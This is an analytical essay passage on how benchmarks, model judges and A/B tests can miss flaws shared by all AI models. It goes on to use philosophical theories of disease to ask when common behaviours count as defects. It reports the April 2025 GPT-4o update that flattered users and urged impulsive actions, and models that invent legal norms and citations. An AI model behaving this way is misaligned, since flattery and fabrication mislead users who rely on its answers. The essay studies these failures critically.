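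In one case, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, which the researchers graded with an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%. The judge therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order, and its scores for both were much higher than those based on the key. The two formats aren't strictly comparable, but it is hard to see why a model would get so many more answers right without the options. The study is correlational, since nobody made a model less similar to its judge while keeping everything else the same. All nine judges were open models that are now old.

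An evaluation stops registering a shared flaw when the judge has it too. A judge that treats a common falsehood as true marks it correct, so if every model repeats the falsehood, every score goes up and the results don't show the error. If one model then gives the true answer, the judge marks it wrong. This is worse than a ranking by votes, where a model that drops the flaw gains if voters object to the flaw.

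Adding more judges helps less when their errors are correlated. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Kohli's nine judges were worth about 2.2, and by the same formula no number of judges with that correlation could be worth more than 2.6. Mixing stronger and weaker judges adds independent information. Adding five open models to a panel of six leading ones raised its worth from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges, though the larger panel was still slightly less accurate than the GPT, Claude and Grok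 trio.

Grading instructions can also introduce the flaw. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values that tend to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, and found harmless-sounding ones such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They wrote grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed such values, and trained a small Llama model on the judge's scores. After 1,000 training steps, the models agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often when the instructions emphasised these values than when they suppressed them. The effect is modest, and the researchers had selected the values for this purpose. Values picked at random increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others.

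A judge model is much less of a problem when it doesn't have to supply the standard itself. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used must first classify the user's claim as valid, invalid or one of several categories in between, and then classify the reply. Its verdicts matched the majority of human labellers on 275 of 299 examples. Such example-by-example agreement is a better check than the correlation between the judge's and humans' rankings of models, which could be perfect even if the judge scored every model 30 points too high.

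### Keys and test sets made from models' answers

Some evaluators build the answer key from model answers. They ask several models and keep the answer most of them give, or keep only the examples on which enough of them agree. This works as long as only a minority of the models have a given flaw. When four of nine models have a misconception, the other five outvote them and the key is correct. When a fifth model acquires it, the key becomes wrong, and the four models that still answer correctly lose marks.

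Kohli's results show how often this could happen. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if the models had made errors at the same rates but independently. The nine models agreed unanimously on 319 items but were right on only 90.9% of them, which implies that they all gave the same wrong answer on 29 of the 51. An answer key based on their votes would mark all nine models correct on those 29 items, while a tenth model that answered them correctly would lose 2.9 percentage points.

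These figures probably overstate how often all models get a plain fact wrong. Kohli chose the items so that people disagreed strongly on a third of them, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the human majority's. Evaluators can check a small sample of factual questions by hand, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends using such trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share.

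Pruning a test set has a similar effect, even if the answer key is flawless. Questions that every model gets right, or that every model gets wrong, don't affect the ranking, so someone who wants a short test that separates models well will remove both kinds. From Kohli's 1,000 items, this would remove the 290 that all nine models got right and the 51 that they all got wrong. The ranking would stay the same, but the test would lose the 51 errors that all nine models shared, which were about a sixth of the average model's errors.

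These items were not a random sixth either. About half of the models' wrong answers on them were "contradiction", although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the correct labels. Pruning the items would remove some of the best evidence of this systematic bias, and a later model that had overcome it would get no credit for that on the pruned test.

Evaluators have good reason to suspect items that every model fails, because the answer key or the grading may be wrong, as with two of the GPQA questions in the previous section. The sensible response is to have a person check these items, correct or remove the faulty ones, and keep the rest. Pruning leaves part of a shared flaw visible when models fail on different questions. If every model invents a source 30% of the time, but on different questions, those questions still separate the models and stay in the test.

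### Keys made independently

An error rate scored against an independent answer key is an absolute measure, so if every model gets 10 points worse, every error rate rises by 10 points.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* illustrates the work this takes. Law students and a legal team wrote 1,084 questions in ten areas of law. A legal assistant checked each one, a specialist in the area reviewed it, and the two decided together whether to accept it. They dropped 42 and edited 93% of the rest. Each multiple-choice question has a documented legal basis, such as an article of a statute or a ruling.

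On the multiple-choice questions, the 15 models scored between 57.7% and 90.5%. When the researchers had them answer in their own words and scored factual correctness from 0 to 1, no model exceeded 0.45, though comparing these answers across models would still have produced a winner. The models ranked almost the same in both formats, with a rank correlation of 0.94, so the multiple-choice test would have been good enough to choose between them. But it would have been badly misleading about whether to rely on the winner. Only about half of the legal norms the models cited were correct, and the rest were either the wrong norm or didn't exist.

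Such a key can contain errors, which can make a good model look bad. In most areas of law, a single specialist reviewed the questions, and the researchers did not measure how often two specialists would have agreed. Such a key also covers only what its writers thought to ask. This limitation mattered most in the best-known failure to catch sycophancy before release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

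On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the pre-release tests.

The offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions on areas such as mathematics, coding and chat performance, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model. Some of them said that it "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. No evaluation in OpenAI's release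 process tracked sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the good results and released the update.

The A/B test and the offline evaluations failed for different reasons. An A/B test is a relative standard that compares only the old version and the new one. This one resembles the last row of the Bradley-Terry example, because users liked the flaw, or at least the version that contained it. The offline evaluations may well have had sound answer keys, but they could not detect sycophancy because their tests of behaviour were not, in OpenAI's words, "broad or deep enough".

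OpenAI had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its early assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own.

Within two days of the full release, usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

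Judging from the available accounts, people noticed the fault largely because it was a change. OpenAI describes the update as "noticeably more sycophantic", comparing it with the previous version. Some testers were worried about a change in tone, and the remedy was to return to the version users had the week before. Nobody reports having measured a rate of sycophancy and found it too high. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written specification of how its models should behave, did provide an absolute standard by discouraging sycophancy. The staff who tried out the model knew the Spec well, but no one had turned its guidance on sycophancy into a test for releases.

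If this is right, the same behaviour could have gone unnoticed if it had arrived gradually. GPT-4o had received five major updates in ChatGPT since May 2024. If each had made it slightly more flattering, every comparison with the previous version might have missed the change. OpenAI says its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so the older version may also have been sycophantic. Neither account gives a figure for how sycophantic either version was, and restoring the older one removed the increase but did not show how much sycophancy remained.

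OpenAI's two accounts also propose different kinds of remedy. In the first and shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That might help if people tire of flattery, but it still measures what users like. In the second, OpenAI went further and promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the release process and to let behavioural problems, including hallucination, block a release even when the A/B tests look good.

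### The designs compared

In the table below, a design is blind if its result stays the same however bad a flaw becomes, as long as every model has it equally. A design is partly blind if the judge, the testers or the questions affect whether the result stays the same.

| Design | Flaw that every model has equally | What happens when one model drops the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise ranking by votes | Blind | It rises if voters dislike the flaw and falls if they like it |
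| Percentile | Blind | It rises, but the percentile doesn't show how much it improved |
| Comparison with the average model | Blind | Its distance from the average shows how much it improved |
| A/B test of a new version against the old | Blind | The new version wins only if users dislike the flaw |
| Answer key made by majority vote of models | Blind | It loses marks for correct answers |
| Judge model without a reference answer | Partly blind: depends on whether the judge has the flaw | It loses marks if the judge has the flaw and gains if not |
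| Test set without the items that all models failed | Partly blind: shared failures on the same items vanish | It gets no credit for the removed items |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Partly blind: testers notice changes more easily than constant faults | Testers may notice the contrast |
| Judge model with a sound reference answer | Not blind, if it applies the reference correctly | Its score improves |
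| Error rate against an independent key | Not blind, for whatever the questions cover | Its error rate falls by the amount of the improvement |

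## Can a condition that most people have still be a disease?

Nearly everyone gets tooth decay, and dentists still consider it a disease. But medicine also compares people with each other, for example to decide whether a child is abnormally short. In *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, Boorse (1977) tried to explain both practices with one theory of disease. Philosophers of medicine still argue about how well the theory accounts for conditions that many or all people share.

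Boorse begins with the traditional axiom that health is the absence of disease. "Disease" has to include injuries, since otherwise someone who had just died of a gunshot wound could count as perfectly healthy. The axiom is informative only if we can define disease without referring to health.

Simple definitions of disease don't work. If a disease were any condition people would rather not have, being short and needing sleep would be diseases. If it were whatever doctors treat, fertility would count, because doctors prescribe contraceptives. Disease can't be defined by rarity either, because red hair is unusual but healthy, and atherosclerosis, a thickening of the arteries, is unhealthy even though nearly everyone has it. Boorse's definition still uses statistics, but combines them with the idea of biological function.

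### The biostatistical theory

Boorse's theory, which he later named the biostatistical theory, has four clauses:

1. The reference class is a group of organisms with the same functional design, specifically an age group of one sex of one species.
2. A normal function of a part or process is the contribution it typically makes, within that class, to an individual's survival and reproduction.
3. A member of the class is healthy if each of its parts is ready to carry out its normal functions, whenever the usual occasions for them arise, with at least typical efficiency.
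4. A disease is a kind of condition inside the body that makes at least one of these abilities less efficient than is typical.

The second clause separates functions from side effects. A heart pumps blood and also makes sounds, but only the pumping helps people survive, so only pumping is its function. The contribution must also be typical. A squirrel might avoid being hit by a car because its tail got caught in a crack, but that doesn't make protection against cars a function of squirrels' tails.

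The third clause requires readiness because the body performs many functions only occasionally. Haemophiliacs who never get injured still have a disease, since their blood would not clot properly if they were injured. "At least typical" means that an exceptionally good heart, such as a long-distance runner's, is healthy. Efficiency is also different from output. The thyroid's function is to secrete the right amount of hormones, so a thyroid that secretes too much is inefficient, like one that secretes too little.

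Boorse holds that convention sets how far below typical efficiency a part must fall to count as diseased. He thinks the exact cutoff rarely matters, because most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard.

The theory needs statistics because otherwise people would count as ill for lacking abilities that no human has. Cats see much better in the dark than people, but a person has night blindness only if they see worse in the dark than is typical for humans. Likewise, a person who can't make insulin has diabetes because humans typically make it, but being unable to make vitamin C is normal because humans typically can't. Harm would be a poor substitute for typicality here. Boorse suggests that the inability to smell carbon monoxide probably kills more people each year than partial colour blindness, yet only colour blindness is a disease.

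Boorse also claims that the theory is free of value judgements. Biologists can discover what human kidneys typically do and how efficiently without deciding what is good for anyone. Whether to treat a disease is a separate question. Some diseases are useful, as when cowpox protects someone during a smallpox epidemic.

### Diseases that everyone has

The fourth clause seems to imply that no typical condition can be a disease. Boorse lists apparent counterexamples, including tooth decay, lung irritation from polluted air, atherosclerosis, and enlarged prostates in old men.

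Part of his answer is that the theory compares each part of the body separately. Suppose everyone has one decayed tooth out of 28, in a random position. Any particular tooth is sound in about 27 of 28 people, so a decayed one functions worse than that tooth typically does. Everyone therefore has a disease, even though having one decayed tooth is typical.

This works only if the damage is in different places in different people. It fails for smog that irritates everyone's lungs evenly, or for arteries that thicken throughout the body after a certain age. Boorse therefore extended the fourth clause to include any limitation on functional ability "caused by environmental agents". The extended clause counts smog-irritated lungs as diseased even if everyone breathes the same smog.

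The extended clause does not cover an inherited defect that everyone has, because no environmental agent causes it and no one functions better. Boorse accepts the consequence that there can be no universal genetic disease. The same reasoning makes normal ageing healthy, since he compares old people with others of the same age, although some medical authors list the declines of ageing as diseases. He calls it a puzzle why medicine doesn't always treat old age as a stage with its own norms. (Bone-density scores, for example, often compare older patients with young adults.)

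*Defining Dysfunction* (Schwartz, 2007) reports that Boorse discussed dropping the environmental clause in 2002 because of several challenges. One difficulty is that every environment limits what bodies can do. Thin mountain air limits how fast people can run, but a healthy visitor to the Andes does not have a disease for that reason alone. To distinguish smog from thin air, the clause would need a baseline for what an environment should allow, and Boorse didn't provide one in 1977.

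### Common diseases and healthy populations

Schwartz argues that the same problem arises with diseases that affect a large minority of people rather than a majority. His example is Mr Smith, a 70-year-old man with heart failure. Doctors measure how well a heart pumps by its ejection fraction, the share of the blood in its main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. The average is around 60%. After a heart attack, Mr Smith's fell to 50%, which is still in the normal range, and a few years later it fell to 20%. Fluid now leaks into his lungs and he is short of breath.

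Schwartz interprets Boorse as defining dysfunction by frequency, so that an organ is dysfunctional if it functions roughly two standard deviations or more below the mean for its reference class. This correctly classifies Mr Smith's heart as dysfunctional if it is in the lowest 1%. But Schwartz says that if 10 or 20% of men Mr Smith's age had an ejection fraction of 20%, their hearts would no longer count as dysfunctional, even though the men would be just as short of breath.

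Some diseases are this common. Hip dysplasia, a serious joint dysfunction, affects more than 30% of dogs in some breeds. Enlarged prostates cause serious urinary problems in more than 17% of men over 70, and 16% of people over 85 have Alzheimer's-type dementia. The environmental clause doesn't account for these conditions, because none has a clear environmental cause that would explain why it is so common.

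The distribution determines how common a disease can become before this rule misses it. In a normal distribution, only about 2.3% of the class lies more than two standard deviations below the mean. But suppose that a share p of men have an ejection fraction of 20% and everyone else has 60%. The mean is then 60 − 40p and the standard deviation is 40√(p(1 − p)), so the sick men are √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations below the mean. That distance falls from 3 when p is 10% to 2 when p is 20% and about 1.5 when p is 30%.

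In any distribution, at most a fifth of the values can lie two or more standard deviations below the mean, so a rule with that threshold can never classify more than that share of a reference class as diseased. Schwartz's figure of 10% depends on the shape of the distribution, but the rule fails for a breed in which 30% of dogs have bad hips, whatever the distribution.

His other objection is that the frequency rule finds dysfunction even in a healthy population. Suppose that all 20-year-old men have ejection fractions between 50 and 70%, so none of them has heart failure. The rule still classifies the lowest 1 or 2% as dysfunctional, because every population has a lowest 1 or 2%. His two objections match the two errors in the example of the five AI models, where a rate of 48% looked ordinary in a bad group and a rate of 2% looked deviant in a good one.

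### Moving the line according to consequences

To repair the frequency-based account, Schwartz adds a second factor, the negative consequences of a given level of functioning. If the consequences are severe, the line between normal and dysfunctional rises, so more of the population falls below it. If there are none, the line drops, possibly until nobody falls below it.

He illustrates this with two imaginary brain areas, A1 and A2, that help to coordinate movement and lose cells with age. Among 70-year-old men, those in the lowest 30% for A1 have symptoms of moderate Parkinson's disease. For A2, only the lowest 2% have them. Schwartz thinks doctors would look for the cause of the symptoms and judge A1 to be dysfunctional in the lowest 30% and A2 in the lowest 2%. A rule based on frequency alone would set the same cutoff for both areas.

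The repair depends on which consequences count. Schwartz counts effects that significantly reduce the ability of a part, or of the whole organism, to do something that has been standard in the species for a long time. Counting only effects on survival and reproduction could leave out blindness, since a blind person in a supportive society may live as long and have as many children as anyone else. It would be too broad to count whatever people dislike, because a vain man might be upset that his ejection fraction is only 50%.

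The repair gives the intended answers for heart failure and for the healthy 20-year-olds. Schwartz also tests it on hay fever, which seems too mild to have negative consequences. Hay fever still counts as a disease under the repair, because a blocked nose is worse at warming and moistening air and so has lost some of a standard ability.

The repair is harder to apply to diseases without symptoms. In one of Schwartz's cases, 2% of people have some liver cells that can no longer remove a certain toxin, but the liver has so much spare capacity that it works normally. He wants to classify the cells as dysfunctional, and counts their inability to do what liver cells have long done as the required negative consequence. But this only restates that the cells function badly. If a loss of function can be its own negative consequence, the repair no longer depends on two separate factors, only on how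 large the loss is.

Menopause raises a different problem, which Schwartz doesn't discuss in connection with his repair. A woman who goes through it at 50 loses an ability that is standard for the human species, so a strict reading would make menopause a disease. Schwartz regards it as normal at that age. He can get this result by asking what is standard for women her age, but then a loss that has long been typical of an age group doesn't count as having negative consequences, however unpleasant it is. Dementia at 85 would still be a disease on this reading, because most people that age don't have it. If some form of dementia had always affected most 100-year-olds, it would be normal for them.

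The repair therefore answers both objections for diseases that a minority has, but not for every condition that a majority has. It also leaves much to judgement, because Schwartz gives no formula for weighing frequency against consequences and admits that "significant" is ambiguous. Boorse would not welcome making disease depend on harm to the patient, and in *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique* (2024) he still defends his theory against a rival that requires harm. But Schwartz's criterion is narrower than harm, because it ignores effects that matter only to a particular patient.

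### Comparing efficiency before counting people

In *Health and Functional Efficiency*, Hausman (2014) agrees with Schwartz that frequency alone can't determine what is diseased, but denies that Boorse's theory implies otherwise. As he reads it, Boorse first compares levels of efficiency and uses statistics only to choose which level counts as adequate.

Hausman defines one set of capacities as more efficient than another if it makes the system it belongs to more likely to achieve its goal. The kidneys' goal, for example, is to remove waste from the blood. The comparison doesn't depend on how common either set of capacities is. If George can walk only a couple of blocks before his hip becomes too painful, and Peter can walk for miles but can't jog, Peter's hip is healthier than George's, however many other people have hips like theirs.

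The comparison also has to come first, as Hausman shows with the thyroid. Normal blood levels of the thyroid hormone triiodothyronine are 0.8 to 1.8 micrograms per litre. Much higher levels cause weight loss and muscle weakness, and much lower ones cause obesity and fatigue. Laboratory staff could record how common each hormone level is without knowing these effects, but they couldn't say how common each level of efficiency is until someone had worked out which hormone levels serve the body better.

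Statistics then provide the median efficiency, which Hausman expects to be adequate in nearly all cases because natural selection favours parts that work. On his reading of Boorse, a part is diseased if it functions much worse than the median, whether 1% or 40% of people have such a part. Boorse's 1977 paper supports both this reading and Schwartz's. Boorse places normal functioning within or above a "central region" of the distribution, which suggests a cutoff based on a share of the population. On the same page, he writes that abnormal functioning lies "more than a certain distance below the population mean", which suggests a cutoff based on a gap in efficiency.

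The table again uses the simplified population in which every man has an ejection fraction of either 20% or 60%. Ejection fraction serves as a proxy for efficiency.

| Men with an ejection fraction of 20% | Mean ejection fraction | Sick men's distance below the mean | Median ejection fraction | Sick men's distance below the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59.6% | 9.9 standard deviations | 60% | 40 points |
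| 10% | 56% | 3.0 standard deviations | 60% | 40 points |
| 30% | 48% | 1.5 standard deviations | 60% | 40 points |
| 60% | 36% | 0.8 standard deviations | 20% | none |

As the disease spreads, the distance from the mean in standard deviations shrinks steadily, because the sick men lower the mean and widen the spread. The distance from the median stays at 40 points until half the men are sick. Measuring from the median also works for healthy populations. If the median 20-year-old has an ejection fraction of 60% and the lowest has 50%, the gap is only 10 points, and doctors did not consider 50% abnormal in Mr Smith.

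On Hausman's reading, the theory can answer both of Schwartz's objections as long as fewer than half of the reference class has the disease. It doesn't determine how much worse than the median counts as disease. Hausman thinks this matters less than it seems, because the comparison between George's hip and Peter's holds wherever the line is drawn. The line matters more in practical decisions, such as who qualifies for disability payments.

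### When more than half are ill

The last row of the table shows the remaining problem. Once most men have failing hearts, the median heart is a failing heart. Garson's *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function* quotes a similar objection that the philosopher Karen Neander made in 1991. She argued that on a statistical definition, people would stop being diseased if enough of them fell ill, "which is nonsense".

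Her objection applies to functions as well as to the line between health and disease. If nobody's eyes could see any more, seeing would no longer be a typical contribution of eyes to survival, so by Boorse's second clause it would not be their function. Not seeing would then not be a failure of function. Such cases may actually occur. Schwartz knew of no universal diseases, but Garson gives radiation poisoning in frogs and toads as an example of dysfunction throughout a population, and expects climate change to cause more.

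Boorse replied in a 2002 paper that what is typical of a species should be judged over a period of its history. That period must be longer than "a lifetime or two" and may cover millennia. If an epidemic blinded everyone today, blindness would still be atypical of humans, because human eyes worked for most of that period.

This answer works for sudden epidemics but eventually fails if the condition persists. Suppose that the reference class always covers the last ten generations, all of equal size, and that from some point on every man is born with an ejection fraction of 20% instead of 60%. After one generation, 10% of the men in the class have failing hearts, with ejection fractions 3 standard deviations below the mean. After three generations, 30% of the men have failing hearts, and their ejection fractions are only 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, so a rule with a threshold of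 two standard deviations no longer detects the disease. A rule based on the median works for longer, but after six generations the median is also 20%, and a longer reference period would only delay this.

Garson thinks the reply also undermines one of Boorse's main arguments against rival theories, such as those that define a part's function by what natural selection favoured it for. Boorse had argued that functions don't depend on history, and that lions that suddenly came into existence without ancestors would still have organs with functions. If "typical" covers centuries of history, those organs have no functions on his own theory either. This weakens his case against the rival theories, but not his answer to epidemics.

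*Statistical theories of functions and the problem of epidemic disease* (Kraemer, 2013) develops a new statistical theory to handle both epidemic and universal diseases. It defines the normal range of a trait as within two standard deviations of the mean of its effects in a reference class. On this theory, a trait can keep a function even if some generations never have occasion for it, as long as the trait would typically have performed the function had the occasion arisen.

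This allowance helps when the occasion for an organ to function never arises, but an epidemic usually damages the organ itself, so it would fail even if the occasion arose. The normal range doesn't solve the problem either, because no more than a fifth of any reference class can lie two standard deviations or more below its mean. A theory that uses this range can count an epidemic among most living people as disease only if the reference class also includes other individuals, such as healthy earlier generations. The theory then has the same time limit as Boorse's reply.

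Hausman instead compares a population's functioning with functioning in benchmark environments, meaning widespread, stable and long-lasting ones in which the species has sustained itself. He does this because scurvy is typical in a population that lives entirely without vitamin C. Benchmark environments provide the baseline that Boorse's environmental clause lacked. They don't have to be current environments, so median functioning in them need not change when everyone's diet gets worse.

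Hausman also departs from Boorse by denying that the median always defines health. Teeth without decay are readily attainable in some environments, so they set the standard even if they are rare. He also counts functioning that seriously threatens the body's goals, as in severe diarrhoea or paralysis, as diseased however common it is, provided that better functioning is not extremely rare. These additions let the theory classify most universal diseases correctly, but it is no longer purely statistical.

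Even so, an inherited defect that every human has always had would count as normal, since nobody has ever functioned better. This fits how doctors treat the inability to make vitamin C. All humans inherit this limitation, and it can be fatal when the diet lacks the vitamin, but doctors classify only the resulting scurvy as a disease. Anyone who wants to classify such a limitation as a disease needs another way to explain why people are not ill for seeing worse in the dark than cats.

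### Choosing the reference class

All these versions of the theory assume that biologists know which people to compare with each other. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, questions this assumption. Boorse compares women with women because a testosterone level that is normal for men is a sign of disease in a woman. But if the theory allows separate classes for women and men, it needs a reason not to allow one for heavy drinkers. If most heavy drinkers had damaged livers, a damaged liver would be typical of their class and would therefore count as healthy.

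Excluding heavy drinkers as a class because their livers are diseased would be circular, since the theory is supposed to define disease. Boorse requires a natural class of organisms with a uniform functional design, but Kingma finds that none of these requirements excludes the wrong classes. Diseases occur in nature, and people with Down's syndrome resemble each other in recognisable ways and have a condition that is as genetic as being male. Evolution doesn't settle the matter either, since natural selection maintains some diseases, such as sickle-cell anaemia.

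Boorse's environmental clause offers an answer to the example of the drinkers, though Kingma doesn't discuss it. If alcohol is an environmental agent, the damage it does to the liver is a disease in any reference class. But the clause doesn't cover genetic conditions, so it gives no reason to reject a separate class for people with Down's syndrome. Boorse has also considered dropping the clause.

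In *A note on being healthy*, Wiśniewski proposes a more general rule, which admits only natural classes whose shared features don't reduce survival or reproduction below the average for the species. This excludes heavy drinkers without having to classify them as ill. In a reply with the same title, Kingma (2012) points out that men die younger than women in nearly all societies, so the rule may exclude men too. The problem is worse for age, because people of 85 have much worse prospects of survival and reproduction than the average human, yet the theory needs a class for them.

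The choice of comparison group also depends on circumstances. In a later paper, Kingma defends her argument that the theory can't account for diseases that are the normal result of harmful environments. A poisoned liver, for instance, may behave just as any liver would after the same dose. Hausman replied that the theory should compare the poisoned liver's capacities with those of the whole reference class, not just other poisoned livers. Kingma answers that this fails for ordinary processes such as sleep. A sleeping person hears and reacts less well than most people at that moment, so a comparison that ignored sleep would presumably count every sleeper as ill.

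In her 2007 paper, Kingma anticipates a different defence. Boorse could say that the concept of disease simply involves comparisons by age and sex, and that other comparisons would define other concepts. He had written in another context that choosing wood over concrete for a house is evaluative, but that this doesn't make the concept of wood evaluative.

Kingma accepts the point but thinks it leaves the theory unable to settle disputed cases. She imagines a second theory that is identical to Boorse's except that it also divides people by sexual orientation. Homosexuality is a disease on Boorse's theory, because it reduces reproduction compared with other men or women of the same age, but it is normal on the second theory. (Boorse accepts that his theory classifies it as a disease, but denies that this makes it bad or in need of treatment.) The facts about reproduction are the same in both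 theories, so they can't show which one is right.

Boorse's best answer is probably his own 1977 standard, that an analysis of disease should explain which conditions medicine classifies as diseases. That standard gives a good reason to reject a separate reference class for heavy drinkers, because doctors regard cirrhosis as a disease in drinkers too. A statistical theory can therefore give factual answers once its reference classes are fixed, which is the more modest claim that Kingma allows. But where people dispute the medical classification, agreement with medical practice can't show which reference class is correct.

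## What makes a common behaviour a defect in an AI model?

Statistical theories of disease have difficulty classifying a condition as a disease when most of a population has it. The same problem arises with a model that sides with mistaken users 48% of the time when the average is also 48%. Calling this a defect requires a standard that doesn't depend on how many models share the behaviour. Philosophers have proposed several, based on a thing's history, its design, its effects or the alternatives to it. Most of them were thinking of organs, people or ordinary machines, so applying their ideas to sycophancy and hallucination is an extrapolation.

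### What training selected

According to the selected-effects account, which the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander helped develop, a part's function is whatever natural selection favoured it for. Hearts exist because they helped earlier animals survive by pumping blood, so a heart that can't pump is dysfunctional even if no other heart can pump either. Griffiths and Matthewson defend this account against Boorse's statistical theory in *Evolution, dysfunction and disease*. They would diagnose "an epidemic of dysfunction" if every instance of a trait stopped doing what selection had favoured it for.

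Griffiths and Matthewson define a trait's function by the recent selection that has maintained it, not by what first produced it. Boorse objected that this leaves unclear how recent the selection must be. For example, pale colour camouflages moths on clean bark, but if soot blackens the trees, it is unclear how long they must stay black before camouflage is no longer the colour's function. Griffiths and Matthewson reply that functions change gradually, and that medicine also sets sharp cut-offs where differences are continuous, as it does for obesity.

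Training resembles natural selection in that it reinforces behaviour that scores well, which helps explain why the finished model behaves as it does. The resemblance is loose, since training mostly adjusts one network instead of breeding a population. But if it is close enough to give behaviours functions, and training rewarded flattery, then flattery is a selected effect and not a malfunction. The awkward consequence is that a copy of the model that stopped flattering people would be the faulty one.

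Flattery can be a selected effect of training even if developers meant to reward helpfulness. Hausman suggested a similar side effect in biology: the liver might do some of its essential work only as a by-product of what selection favoured. Griffiths and Matthewson reply that any effect that improves fitness also strengthens selection for the trait, so it counts as a selected effect too. By the same reasoning, if agreeing with the user earned an answer even slightly more reward, agreement is a selected effect alongside whatever else earned reward.

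The evidence that preference training causes sycophancy is mixed, as the studies of open models showed. But the problem remains even if the flattery comes from an earlier stage, in which training rewards a model for predicting human text, some of which is flattering. Hallucination raises the same problem if grading rewards guessing, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes, because a confident guess is then a selected effect.

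In a close parallel from medicine, Kingma objected that some traits favoured by natural selection are disorders in modern circumstances, such as excessive violence and attention-seeking. Griffiths and Matthewson reply that people either don't regard such traits as diseases or disagree about whether they are. They add that a trait could be part of people's evolved design and still be deplorable. This reply is reasonable, but it means that an objection to flattery has to rest on something other than the trait's history.

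The account also still relies on comparison with peers. Schwartz imagines five inherited variants that leave an average of 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 offspring. Selection favours the second variant over the first but disfavours it compared with the other three, so the numbers don't determine where dysfunction begins. Preference training compares answers similarly. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested usually ranked a sycophantic reply above a bare correction but below an explained one. Whether training selects for the sycophantic reply therefore depends on which other replies it is compared with. Griffiths and Matthewson concede that philosophers have neglected parts that work badly without failing completely, although they expect evolutionary biology to supply the tools for analysing them.

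### Specifications and promises

Unlike natural selection, a manufacturer has intentions. Schwartz illustrates the difference with his cheap home-office laser printer. It is slower and less durable than many others, but it is in perfect working order because it does what its makers planned. Suppose printers of this model leave the factory printing anywhere from 8 to 12 pages per minute. The manufacturer's specifications, its advertised promises and what buyers generally understand determine which of those speeds are normal.

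By this standard, a whole line of printers can be defective, because every one of them might fall short of what the manufacturer promised. The standard also separates what a developer wants from what training happens to reward. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, was defective because its flattery violated OpenAI's own Model Spec, even if the new reward based on users' ratings had favoured it.

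But Schwartz's three sources can disagree. A developer might require accuracy in its specification, advertise its chatbot as a research assistant, and warn users in small print that answers may be wrong. Buyers' understanding is the least stable of the three. If every chatbot invents citations, buyers will eventually expect it, and their expectations will follow the peer average. A written specification changes only when its owner rewrites it, but a developer that promises very little will rarely sell a model that counts as defective. That is acceptable for a printer's speed, which buyers can look up, but less acceptable for false statements that users can't recognise.

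### When every copy behaves alike

A badly assembled printer can be worse than others of its model, but copies of a program don't differ in this way. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) ask whether software can malfunction at all. They distinguish a type, such as a camera model, from its tokens, the individual cameras.

A token, or individual instance of a type, can malfunction in two ways. It dysfunctions if it does its job less reliably or effectively than people can justifiably expect of its type. It misfunctions if it does its job but has an undesirable side effect, like a camera that takes good pictures but overheats and may burn its owner.

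Dysfunction in this sense is relative, so a cheap dart gun that often misses is not dysfunctional if it hits the target as often as other guns of the same type. Floridi and colleagues warn against comparing a broken dart gun only with other broken ones, but they set aside the question of how to choose the right comparison.

"On Malfunctioning Software" concludes that a copy of a program can't dysfunction, or fail to do what it was designed to do, because all copies contain the same instructions and only the hardware can make one perform worse than another. If a programmer means to multiply two numbers but writes code that adds them, every copy adds correctly, and the mistake is in the design. The paper also concludes that a single copy can't misfunction, or have unintended side effects that normal copies lack, because there are no normal copies to compare it with. In 2008, for example, every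 copy of an update to the game EVE Online reused the name of a file that the operating system needed to start up, and several thousand computers wouldn't start. By the same reasoning, a sycophantic chatbot would not be a malfunctioning copy, because every copy of that release has the same tendency to flatter.

A whole type can still misfunction, however, if it meets three conditions:

1. Using its tokens typically produces some side effect.
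2. The side effect gives people a reason not to use them.
3. In principle, there are comparable types with the same function that don't produce the side effect.

A gas cooker came on the market without an adequate heat shield, so it cooked food well but tended to scorch the floor under the oven. Floridi and colleagues count this as a misfunction of the type, but they don't count pollution from cars with combustion engines as one. They base the distinction on whether the effect is avoidable, meaning that a comparably useful alternative is available without extraordinary effort. They reject the explanation that all cars pollute while most ovens don't scorch the floor. Pollution may come to count as a misfunction as cleaner cars become widely available. A behaviour can therefore become a defect because technology improves, even if the product hasn't changed.

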